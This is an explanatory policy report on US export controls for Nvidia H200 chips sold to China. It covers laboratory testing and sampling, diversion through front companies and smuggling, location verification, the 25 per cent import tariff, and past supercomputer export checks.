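Another way to cheat is to draw samples until one passes. Karamuk and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which an auditor draws 100. The sample has a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten. If the list's owner can secretly draw five samples and show only the best, the chance rises to 88 per cent. An exporter could do much the same under the January rule by hiring another laboratory after a failure. If 100 of 10,000 chips were wrong and each sample contained 295, five attempts would raise the chance of getting at least one clean sample from 5 to about 23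 per cent. BIS could prevent this by requiring exporters to register each draw in advance and report every result.

### From the laboratory to the aircraft

If the other 9,705 chips stay in the exporter's warehouse without seals while the laboratory tests 295, the exporter can replace them with other chips. Testing 9,500 chips instead would not prevent this, because the exporter could make the swap after the last test.

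Numbered seals that show tampering would make a swap much harder. The laboratory or a customs officer should apply them, since an exporter could replace its own seals. Los Alamos National Laboratory uses such seals for nuclear material. Wendelberger describes inventory lists that give the location, identity and seal number of each item. Staff check that each seal is intact and select only unsealed items for new measurements. For chips, the laboratory could seal each box after comparing its contents with the list, and print the serial and seal numbers on the certificate.

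The sampled chips need the same care because they go back into the shipment after the test, unless the laboratory has opened or damaged them. If the exporter replaces opened or damaged chips with spares, the spares should come from the registered list or go through the same checks.

The sealed boxes may then pass through a freight company's warehouse and an airport before they leave for China. At the airport, a customs officer could compare the seal numbers with those on the certificate and open a few boxes at random to scan the chips. If a seal was broken, the laboratory would have to check that box again.

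A server maker that installs the boards in servers after the test has to break the seals. The laboratory would have to either recheck the serial numbers and reseal the finished servers, or wait until the servers were complete before drawing its sample.

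## What can a test before shipment not establish?

A laboratory that tests chips can check only statements about the chips. Much of a licence application concerns other things, such as who the buyer is, who will use the chips and where they will be a year later. The table lists six false statements a seller or buyer could make, and who could catch each one.

| False statement | Could the laboratory catch it? | What else could? |
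|---|---|---|
| "These are all H200s" (some are better chips) | Yes, if its sample includes one | Customs officers who open boxes |
| "Nobody can switch on the inactive parts" | Sometimes, with the maker's files or a photograph of the silicon | Questions from BIS to the maker |
| "We are sending no more than the licence allows" | Only within one shipment | Export records for all shipments |
| "The buyer is an independent civilian company" | No | Company records, visits to the buyer |
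| "No military user will have access" | No | Customer screening, data-centre records |
| "The chips will stay where we deliver them" | No | Inspections after delivery, location checks |

A laboratory can count the chips it receives, but that count alone cannot establish whether exports are within the cap of half of US sales. Checking the cap also requires the total of all earlier exports and the total of US sales, and the exporter supplies the sales figure.

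### An approved buyer with an empty office

In 2026 the Commerce Department approved New Matrix, a Chinese company little more than a year old, to assemble H200s into AI servers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Business Times, reports that journalists who later went looking for the company found an empty office in a Beijing industrial park. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. When the company was approved, its registered address was a compound where thousands of other firms exist on paper.

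Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that the United States put on its Entity List in 2024. The list restricts American trade with the organisations it names. Two analysts told the reporters that New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road. The article does not show that any chips reached a forbidden user, and New Matrix, as a young assembler, could be working in someone else's factory. But the reporters' doubts are about who the real customer is, which an export licence is supposed to settle.

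The same newspaper had found a similar case in September. Maginfra, another recently founded company with a licence for H200s, had a small locked room as its address, and workers on the floor had never seen anyone use it. Analysts believed the company was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The two companies share staff and patents.

New Matrix and Maginfra apparently got approval to build servers for other customers, so even a thorough check of either company wouldn't identify the final user. A laboratory certificate wouldn't help vet the company or identify the final user. Tests of identical chips would produce the same technical findings whether the chips were going to New Matrix or to Baidu, one of the best-known approved buyers.

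Other approved companies clearly operate, but their connections are hard to judge. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology works partly from a data centre owned by Range, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors. Several of Yindun's executives are relatives of Range's founder. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military. These ties don't prove that the military will use the chips, and officials could reasonably disagree about how close a tie must be to justify refusing a licence.

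According to *NYT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of the investigation, about twenty Chinese companies have received approval. BIS responded that it reviews every application carefully, and Nvidia said that its sales support American jobs. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the reporters she doubted that either BIS or Nvidia was checking enough to ensure that buyers kept to their licences.

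### Chips that never reach a laboratory

Smugglers don't apply for licences, so their chips bypass the test. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas) describes the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. The Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Court documents state that the owner and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

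Prosecutors also charged two businessmen who had not been tried when the office published its account. They allege that one man's associates bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. The other man allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China.

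A laboratory could have recognised an H200 under a SANDKYAN label within minutes from its memory size and the details it sends to the host computer. But nobody in the scheme had any reason to send a chip to a laboratory. Investigators had to find the chips themselves, and they seized more than $50 million worth.

Such cases can involve thousands of chips. Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 for an H200 in early 2026, so $160 million would buy roughly 5,900 of them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

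In November 2026, The Indian Express reported on a study that looked for traces of banned chips in leading Chinese AI models whose weights anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns in the weights that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Chinese companies to buy. Even if the patterns are reliable, they can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them in another country.

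### Many permitted chips together

A shipment can also pass the test without any cheating and still deliver a great deal of computing power. The limit of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) applies to each chip separately. Ten thousand H200s, each below the limit, add up to about 158 million TPP. That is 13 times the 12 million TPP at which BIS's November 2026 rule began requiring a licence for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies.

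The export cap limits this total only loosely because BIS tied it to American sales. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 per cent of them in the United States. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips, or about 13.5 billion TPP. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, which CNAS puts at roughly twice the computing power that Chinese factories would produce in 2026.

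Interconnect bandwidth affects how well chips work in large groups, but there is no fixed limit on it. A laboratory therefore has to pass a chip with very fast links as long as the exporter declared them.

### What the critics dispute

CNAS calls the safeguards in the January rule "almost entirely unenforceable". Its list of safeguards includes the laboratory test, but its objections concern the buyers and the supply of chips to American customers. Once chips are in China, their owner can easily pass them to someone else. The Chinese government also encourages civilian companies to work with the military, so a buyer's civilian status is weak evidence of who will benefit. CNAS cites a finding from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military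 were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

In late 2024, researchers discovered that Huawei had probably used Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The chips were for Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910B. Even if every chip had matched its specification, TSMC would still have been supplying a company that it was not allowed to supply.

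The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It expected the success of the controls to depend less on how strictly they are written than on whether American officials can audit them inside China, where the United States has little leverage.

The argument for testing anyway is that the other controls assume the chips have been correctly identified. Suppose a data centre's records show 700 H200s, or about 11.1 million TPP. If the chips were actually B200s, the total would be 25.2 million, more than twice the licensing threshold, and even a perfect audit of the customer list wouldn't reveal the discrepancy. CNAS acknowledges that the test adds an independent check that the chips match the licence application.

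That argument is sound, but the test may not address the most likely lie. A front company has much more to gain from hiding its owners than Nvidia has from hiding B200s in a shipment of H200s, and Nvidia's production records could identify the chips without a laboratory. Visiting more buyers would therefore do more against diversion than improving the test further.

### Visits and customer lists

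In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer either before granting a licence, to see whether it exists and could use the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. A visit before licensing is fairly informative for AI chips, because a large order needs a substantial building. Ten thousand H200s can draw 7 megawatts before counting the cooling, so a small office can't be their final destination. A company that only assembles servers needs a factory instead, and officials would also have to visit its customer.

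After delivery, an official could check for missing chips by picking serial numbers at random and looking for those chips, much as the laboratory samples a shipment to check for wrong chips. The official would need a reliable list of the chips that left the United States. A laboratory could supply one, but the January rule doesn't require it to.

American officials need Beijing's cooperation to carry out these visits in China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* summarises the policy BIS adopted in October 2022 for governments that obstruct them. When a government prevents a check, BIS automatically considers putting the company on the Unverified List, for companies whose good faith it can't confirm, or on the Entity List. This gives a Chinese company a reason to press its government to allow the check. The threat is weaker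 against a shell company, whose owners can abandon it and register another.

A visit also covers only one day. The owner could move the chips the following week, or leave them in place and give a prohibited user remote access. The January rule therefore requires the exporter to collect the buyer's screening procedures and its list of remote users. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass models trained on the chips to users who haven't been disclosed to BIS, unless BIS authorises it.

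The weakness is that the buyer supplies most of the information. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to report its customers against the wishes of the Chinese Communist Party, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. A dishonest buyer can also leave a customer off the list. American officials could compare the list with usage records only if the buyer let them see the records.

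### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to replace some of these visits with a signal from the chip. Researchers most often discuss a method based on timing. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres from the landmark.

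A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, because nothing can make a chip look closer than it is. A slow reply proves very little, since slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is. Without the signature, another computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. An owner can still disconnect the chip, and then the missing reply is the only clue.

Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group spoke of a few hundred miles in early demonstrations, while CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, so small network delays are enough to make the result inaccurate.

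Even the coarser figure would be enough to show that a chip exported to Malaysia had ended up in Shanghai, more than 2,000 miles away. It would help much less with a licensed H200 in Beijing, because that chip is supposed to be in China. The question is which building it is in, and a circle with a 20-mile radius covers most of the city. The working group saw location signals mainly as a way to choose which chips to investigate first, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country.

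On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company presented the step as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. The software runs on the servers and sends readings from the chips to Nvidia. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, CNAS cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, by the end of 2025.

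The software gives weaker evidence for the H200 than for newer chips. Nvidia lists the H200's generation, Hopper, as supported, but offers attestation through the software only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Someone who controls a server of H200s could therefore presumably falsify the readings. Nvidia has not given a start date or details of how it will verify locations, and it plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

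Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that tracks the location of exported AI chips or monitors inventory. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. If the act becomes law, a laboratory could usefully test whether the mechanism works before the chips leave.

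The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a separate bill that the Senate has passed and sent to the House, would reward informants, who can reveal things that no instrument on a chip records. People whose original information leads to a successful case could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines.

### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting them in another country. The chips then pass every test and stay where the exporter sent them. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of smuggling, also ran data centres in South-east Asia for Chinese clients. When BIS moved to restrict such arrangements in November 2026, Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

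The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies only to suppliers that know about the data centre's Chinese customers. Holland & Knight explains that BIS presumes a supplier knows if the data centre won't or can't provide enough information about its customers. The rule also covers indirect use, for example when a Singaporean customer rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

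BIS also extended the control to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting its chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, the change of use itself requires authorisation, according to the National Law Review. This reverses BIS's May guidance, which let "bona fide operators" go on using their chips until further notice but did not define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. Data centres that already serve such customers now have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may face restrictions on future supplies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

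Customers could try to stay below the threshold by spreading their work over several data centres. Ten unconnected data centres with 700 H200s each would have 11.1 million TPP apiece and 111 million together. BIS counts linked data centres as one if they pool their resources. That would catch a single large training run spread over several sites, but separate experiments don't need such links. The Institute for Security and Technology's working group warned of this problem in February. Some members thought that monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower than the workload that officials want to control, which would bring many more ordinary customers under scrutiny.

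BIS also exempted data centres that provide these companies with computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The same H200s could later be used to train a chatbot, and no test of the chips would reveal the change. To detect it, officials would need the data centre's records of what its customers run.

It is also uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. It had advised that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS issued the rule although the bill had not become law. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional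 leaders have also agreed to attach to the defence bill, contains provisions on remote access that might give the control a firmer legal basis.

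## Was the test applied in 2026 to verify chips or to collect a tariff?

The test probably served both purposes, but the tariff explains more about how the government set it up. The licences sent H200s from Taiwan through the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent import duty. That duty would be much easier to defend in court than the share of export revenue the government had sought in 2025. The government could have collected the duty without involving a laboratory, so the test must have had some other purpose. It is hard to judge how much checking the laboratories did, because Nvidia's accounts of the shipments contain no test results.

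### From the first licence to the halt

On 25 February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had a licence to ship a small number of H200s to China, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25 per cent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 April reported that the company still had no revenue from these licences and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in.

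In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed to Congress that the first deliveries had been made. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported in August that these sales made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July. In its filing for that quarter, Nvidia blamed the Chinese government for restricting sales that the US government had licensed. Nvidia had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to need.

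Sales then rose sharply. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, put licensed sales of Hopper products in China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia's forecast for that quarter had assumed no data-centre computing sales in China. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200, but Financial Express (2026) warned against counting the whole sum as H200 revenue. The last column below therefore gives upper estimates, based on the price of about $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were paying early in the year.

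| Quarter ending | Licensed sales to China | Share of data-centre revenue | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | none | none | none |
| 26 July 2026 | under $0.9 billion | under 1% | under 33,000 |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% | about 89,000 |

These figures fit part of a November Reuters report. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries the Reuters account, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Nine such customers would account for all sales in the October quarter.

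Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales, which could represent only about a fifth as many chips. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200s that reached it under the January rule should already have been licensed, tested in an American laboratory and charged the duty. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, some may have arrived by another route, or the figure may be wrong. The accounts that repeat it don't include an explanation. A public total of the chips that laboratories had certified would help settle the question.

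On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Nvidia's board announced a new committee on national security and export controls the same day. Kress's statement came a day after BIS issued its rule on remote access to AI chips, and a week after the departure of Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales.

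Beijing's restrictions are the most likely cause of the halt. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that China had largely refused to accept deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping. The Institute for Security and Technology had described reports in February that Chinese regulators were approving imports selectively, sometimes only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. It expected China to use the H200 as a stopgap while its own production grew. None of these accounts connects the halt with a failed test.

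### What Nvidia disclosed about the tests

Nvidia's filings describe the procedure in one sentence. The licences require the H200s to "go through an inspection process in the United States" before Nvidia ships them to the customer. In the passages on the licences, the company doesn't mention any laboratory, test method, failed batch, testing cost or delay.

This silence is weak evidence about the quality of the tests. A listed company has to tell investors about matters that could affect its results, but H200 sales to China were then under 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, so a failed batch would probably have been too small to mention. Licence information is also confidential, and the January rule doesn't require laboratories to report failures to BIS. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a laboratory tested 295 chips from each shipment or switched on a single board and checked its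 label.

Nvidia blames the Chinese government's restrictions for the months between the first licence and the first deliveries, and these are enough to explain the gap without a delay at the laboratory. Finding a suitable laboratory and agreeing on a procedure may still have taken some of that time.

Readers could judge the test if they knew how many chips the laboratories examined, how they calculated total processing performance (TPP), and how many shipments failed at the first attempt. BIS could publish this information in aggregate without naming a customer or revealing anything about Nvidia's designs. Without it, the successful deliveries show only that the exporter obtained the certificates it needed, assuming it followed the rule.

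### How the test leads to the tariff

The January rule favours only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to import its Taiwanese-made H200s, which makes them liable for duty, before it can send them to China.

The duty comes from a proclamation that President Trump signed on 14 January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets a president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. The proclamation took effect on 15 January, the same day as the BIS rule.

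Its technical limits closely match the two chips that BIS had just made eligible for sale to China. The 25 per cent rate applies to chips in either of two bands:

| Band | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | above 14,000 and below 17,500 | above 4,500 and below 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Upper | above 20,800 and below 21,100 | above 5,800 and below 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

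Nvidia's more powerful B200 is outside both bands, so its importers don't pay this duty. Even an H200 with every block switched on, at a TPP of about 18,690, would exceed the lower band. The proclamation also exempts chips for uses such as American data centres, research and repairs. The White House presented the tariff as a first step that might lead to broader duties on semiconductors, but in its first form it applied mainly to chips passing through the United States on their way to China.

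The tariff would raise almost nothing if Nvidia could reclaim it. US customs law generally lets importers recover 99 per cent of the duty on goods they re-export unused (drawback). Presidents have usually excluded section 232 tariffs from drawback, and Nvidia treats this one as a cost. It told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to.

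The duty on a chip priced at $27,000 could be as much as $6,750, depending on the value declared at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was 75 per cent in the quarter to July. If the H200 earned the same margin, a $6,750 duty would cut Nvidia's gross profit per chip by a third, from about $20,250 to $13,500, and Nvidia would still have a good reason to sell it.

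The duty is also far larger than any plausible cost of testing. For a shipment of 10,000 H200s, it could reach $67.5 million, more than 170 times the roughly $390,000 in interest that the owner would lose while a laboratory tested every chip. If an exporter objected to sending the chips through the United States, the tariff would therefore be its main reason.

Nvidia's figures don't make clear how much the government has collected. A quarter of the $2.4 billion in sales in the October quarter would be $600 million, and sales in the previous quarter could have added at most about $220 million. These sums are much smaller than the roughly $13.5 billion the policy might have raised on the $54 billion of Chinese orders reported in January. By comparison, the United States collected about $195 billion in customs duties in the 2025 fiscal year.

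### Why a duty was safer than a share of revenue

The government had tried to profit from chip sales to China before. In August 2025 it began granting licences for Nvidia's H20, and officials expected at least 15 per cent of the revenue in return. AMD agreed to similar terms for its MI308. Nvidia reported that the government never published a regulation making this a requirement. China then restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia could not sell its stock, so the arrangement produced little money and no court ruling.

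It would have been vulnerable in court for two reasons. First, the US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to bear some relation to the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exporters because it was a percentage of their cargo's value, a poor measure of how much they used the harbours. A 15 per cent share of revenue has the same weakness, because reviewing a licence for $100 million worth of chips doesn't cost a hundred times as much as reviewing one for $1 million.

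The second obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers and forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. Officials could have argued that the companies were paying under a voluntary agreement, and so paying neither a tax nor a fee, but this is hard to accept when the government can refuse a licence to a company that declines to pay.

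An import duty avoids both problems. The Constitution allows Congress to tax imports, and section 232 lets the president act against imports after a Commerce Department investigation. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court let the president use that section to charge fees on imported oil. Customs officers can also collect the money like any other duty, without a contract between the government and the seller.

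The timing also favours the government. A revenue share would depend on a completed sale, but a duty is owed when the chips enter the United States, so Nvidia would owe it even on chips that China later turned away.

Even after the change, a challenger could argue that the 25 per cent duty is really an export tax, because Nvidia imports these chips only to meet the conditions for exporting them. The exemptions for American users would support that argument, since most comparable chips that stay in the country escape the duty. The government could reply that the duty applies on arrival and that an importer without an exemption would owe it wherever the chips went next. The government's argument seems stronger under existing law, though a court might look closely at how neatly the duty fits with the export conditions.

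Nvidia, as the importer, is the company best placed to sue. It warned in May that the tariff might expose it to litigation, but it depends on the same government for its licences. Suing over a duty on sales worth about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue would risk that relationship for a modest gain.

### Did the government need the laboratory?

The Institute for Security and Technology says BIS routed the chips through an American testing laboratory so that the 25 per cent tariff would apply. The order of events supports this. Tom's Hardware reported that the duty and the inspection on US soil were already part of the policy when Trump announced it in December 2025. BIS published its criteria for the laboratory five weeks later.

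Nvidia writes in its filings that the licences require an inspection in the United States and that "as a result" the chips are subject to the tariff. This confirms that the inspection leads to the tariff, but it doesn't show that officials required the inspection in order to collect it.

BIS presented the test as a way to verify the chips. Kessler's wider argument for the sales, that export controls should change with technology while protecting national security, doesn't depend on the tariff.

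There is also good reason to doubt that the test was only a pretext for collecting the tariff. BIS had already limited case-by-case review to exports from the United States, which was enough to bring the chips into the country and make the duty payable, so requiring an independent laboratory added no revenue. Officials interested only in the duty would have had little reason to bar laboratories with Chinese owners or a stake in the sale.

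A defender of the pretext theory could answer that the laboratory test gives the government a public reason, other than taxing the chips, for having Nvidia fly them from Taiwan to the United States and then to China. But BIS hardly needed such a reason for the courts, because the Export Control Reform Act shields most of its decisions from ordinary judicial review. It had more need to reassure Congress, where many members opposed selling the H200 to China at all. An independent certificate helps with that, whether or not the test is demanding.

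The test's location is easier to attribute to the tariff, because flying only a sample to an American laboratory would have answered the same technical questions at a lower cost. Evidence that US officials opened the boxes would support the explanation that whole shipments were brought in mainly for them to inspect, but Nvidia's filings mention only an unnamed "inspection process".

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that BIS staff had been pressed to speed up licence approvals. BIS can approve an application before the test takes place, so this pressure didn't necessarily hurry the laboratories. But it would leave officials less time to question an exporter's choice of laboratory, ask how it intended to draw the sample, or look into buyers such as New Matrix, whose office was empty.

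The tariff gives the government a financial interest in these decisions, because each approved sale can bring in a quarter of the chips' value. No published evidence shows that officials approved a doubtful buyer to collect the duty, and the sums collected were small compared with federal revenue. The policy's supporters had other reasons to want the sales, including Nvidia's market share and the hope of slowing Huawei. The pressure on staff could have come from any of these motives.

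The United States probably routed the chips through its territory to collect the tariff, and required a laboratory test to reassure critics and, to some extent, to check the chips. A chip that enters the country for tax reasons can still be tested thoroughly. But the duty depends only on the chips' arrival, while verification also depends on the sampling, the method and what happens after a failure, and BIS left all three largely to the exporter and the laboratory.

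## How did the United States check exports of supercomputers, encryption and satellites?

The January 2026 rule has a private laboratory check AI chips, but the government used its own staff for three earlier controls. Commerce Department officials visited supercomputers after delivery, government reviewers read technical descriptions of encryption products before export, and Defense Department monitors watched the preparation and launch of American satellites in China.

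### Supercomputers: a limit the makers calculated

From 1991 the Commerce Department used a figure called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. Like TPP, the figure was a calculated peak, and nobody had to test the computer itself. Chip makers had to rate each processor, and computer companies had to rate each complete system, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits government programmes for Congress.

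Experts from government, industry and universities met in December 1997 to judge how well the formula worked. They found that the performance of delivered computers could differ from the calculated figure by up to a factor of two. The SemiAnalysis tests showed that AI chips vary almost as much.

A Commerce Department advisory committee considered replacing the formula with Linpack, a standard benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves large systems of equations. The committee noted that the results would vary with the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Some industry representatives warned that designers could get around any benchmark once the government had chosen it. A laboratory that used one fixed, public test for AI chips would face the same risk.

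In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Tier 3 included China and Russia. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in Tier 3 without a licence, but they needed a licence to sell military buyers there a computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The exporter had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military.

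The main source for these limits was *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. Its central idea was that some computers are impossible to control at a reasonable cost. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade, and sold in large numbers through dealers. By the study's estimate, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already in this group, and those of 7,000 MTOPS would join them by 1997.

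GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for offering no data to support these figures. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not tell GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The study was still right about the direction of change. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor alone was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The government kept raising the limit for countries such as China, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that in January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

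Leaving the decision to exporters quickly reduced the number of licences the Commerce Department issued for these computers, from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters also illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

### Computers that buyers could enlarge

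The MTOPS rating described a computer as the exporter shipped it, but many models had empty slots where the owner could add processors without the maker's help. GAO gives the example of a computer with four slots and one processor, which would probably have left the country without a licence. The buyer could then have added three uncontrolled processors. GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had done this illegally, and they provided no evidence that one had.

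Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up to the Stanford study, suggested rating each computer at the highest performance it could reach. GAO recommended that the government assess this idea and a requirement to physically modify computers so that tier 3 buyers could not upgrade them beyond the limit. Two years later, GAO found that nobody had fully assessed either proposal.

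The same choice arises with switched-off parts of AI chips. At published clock speeds, counting every unit on the silicon would put the MI325X over the TPP limit but leave the H200 under it. The difficulty is deciding what performance a buyer can attain, since a buyer can add a processor to an empty slot, but a blown fuse is meant to be permanent.

Buyers could also link many computers together without modifying any of them. By 2000, engineers had built such clusters from ordinary components, with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. Linking added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. On some work, though, a cluster reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built machines. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. BIS's limit on the total TPP of a data centre, adopted in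 November 2026, addresses much the same problem.

### Visiting every large computer

In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, after which the government had ten days to object. Congress also required the department to visit every such computer after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence.

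The notices worked fairly well. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), exporters filed 938 between February 1998 and March 1999, and the agencies objected to 101, mostly over possible military links. After an objection, the exporter needed a licence. The department approved 16 of those 101 applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which also blocked the sale. Nine of the proposed sales were to buyers that had already received large computers without a licence, so the government doubted some customers that exporters had accepted. Some exporters responded by offering a computer rated below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

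The visits went less well. Officials had to record the computer's serial number and location, find out whether anyone had upgraded it if possible, and ask who had remote access. They also had to judge whether the security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial building. In the first year they completed these checks on 104 of 390 computers:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
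|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |

China refused all visits until June 1998, so officials could not visit 105 of the computers there. It then agreed to allow some visits, but only for sales with a Chinese end-user certificate. Another 82 computers had been shipped without one. The US government did not require exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999. Outside China, officials visited about half of the computers.

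All 104 completed visits were favourable, but in a case that was still open, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The Commerce Department complained that visiting every computer would soon be impossible as computing power rose and prices fell. It gave GAO no analysis to support this, but the argument was sound, because at the original threshold of 2,000 MTOPS the visit requirement would have covered ordinary desktop computers by August 2000.

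The same duty would be even harder to carry out for AI chips, because licensed sales to China may reach tens of thousands of chips in a single quarter. But officials could visit sites instead of counting every chip, and few Chinese companies have licences.

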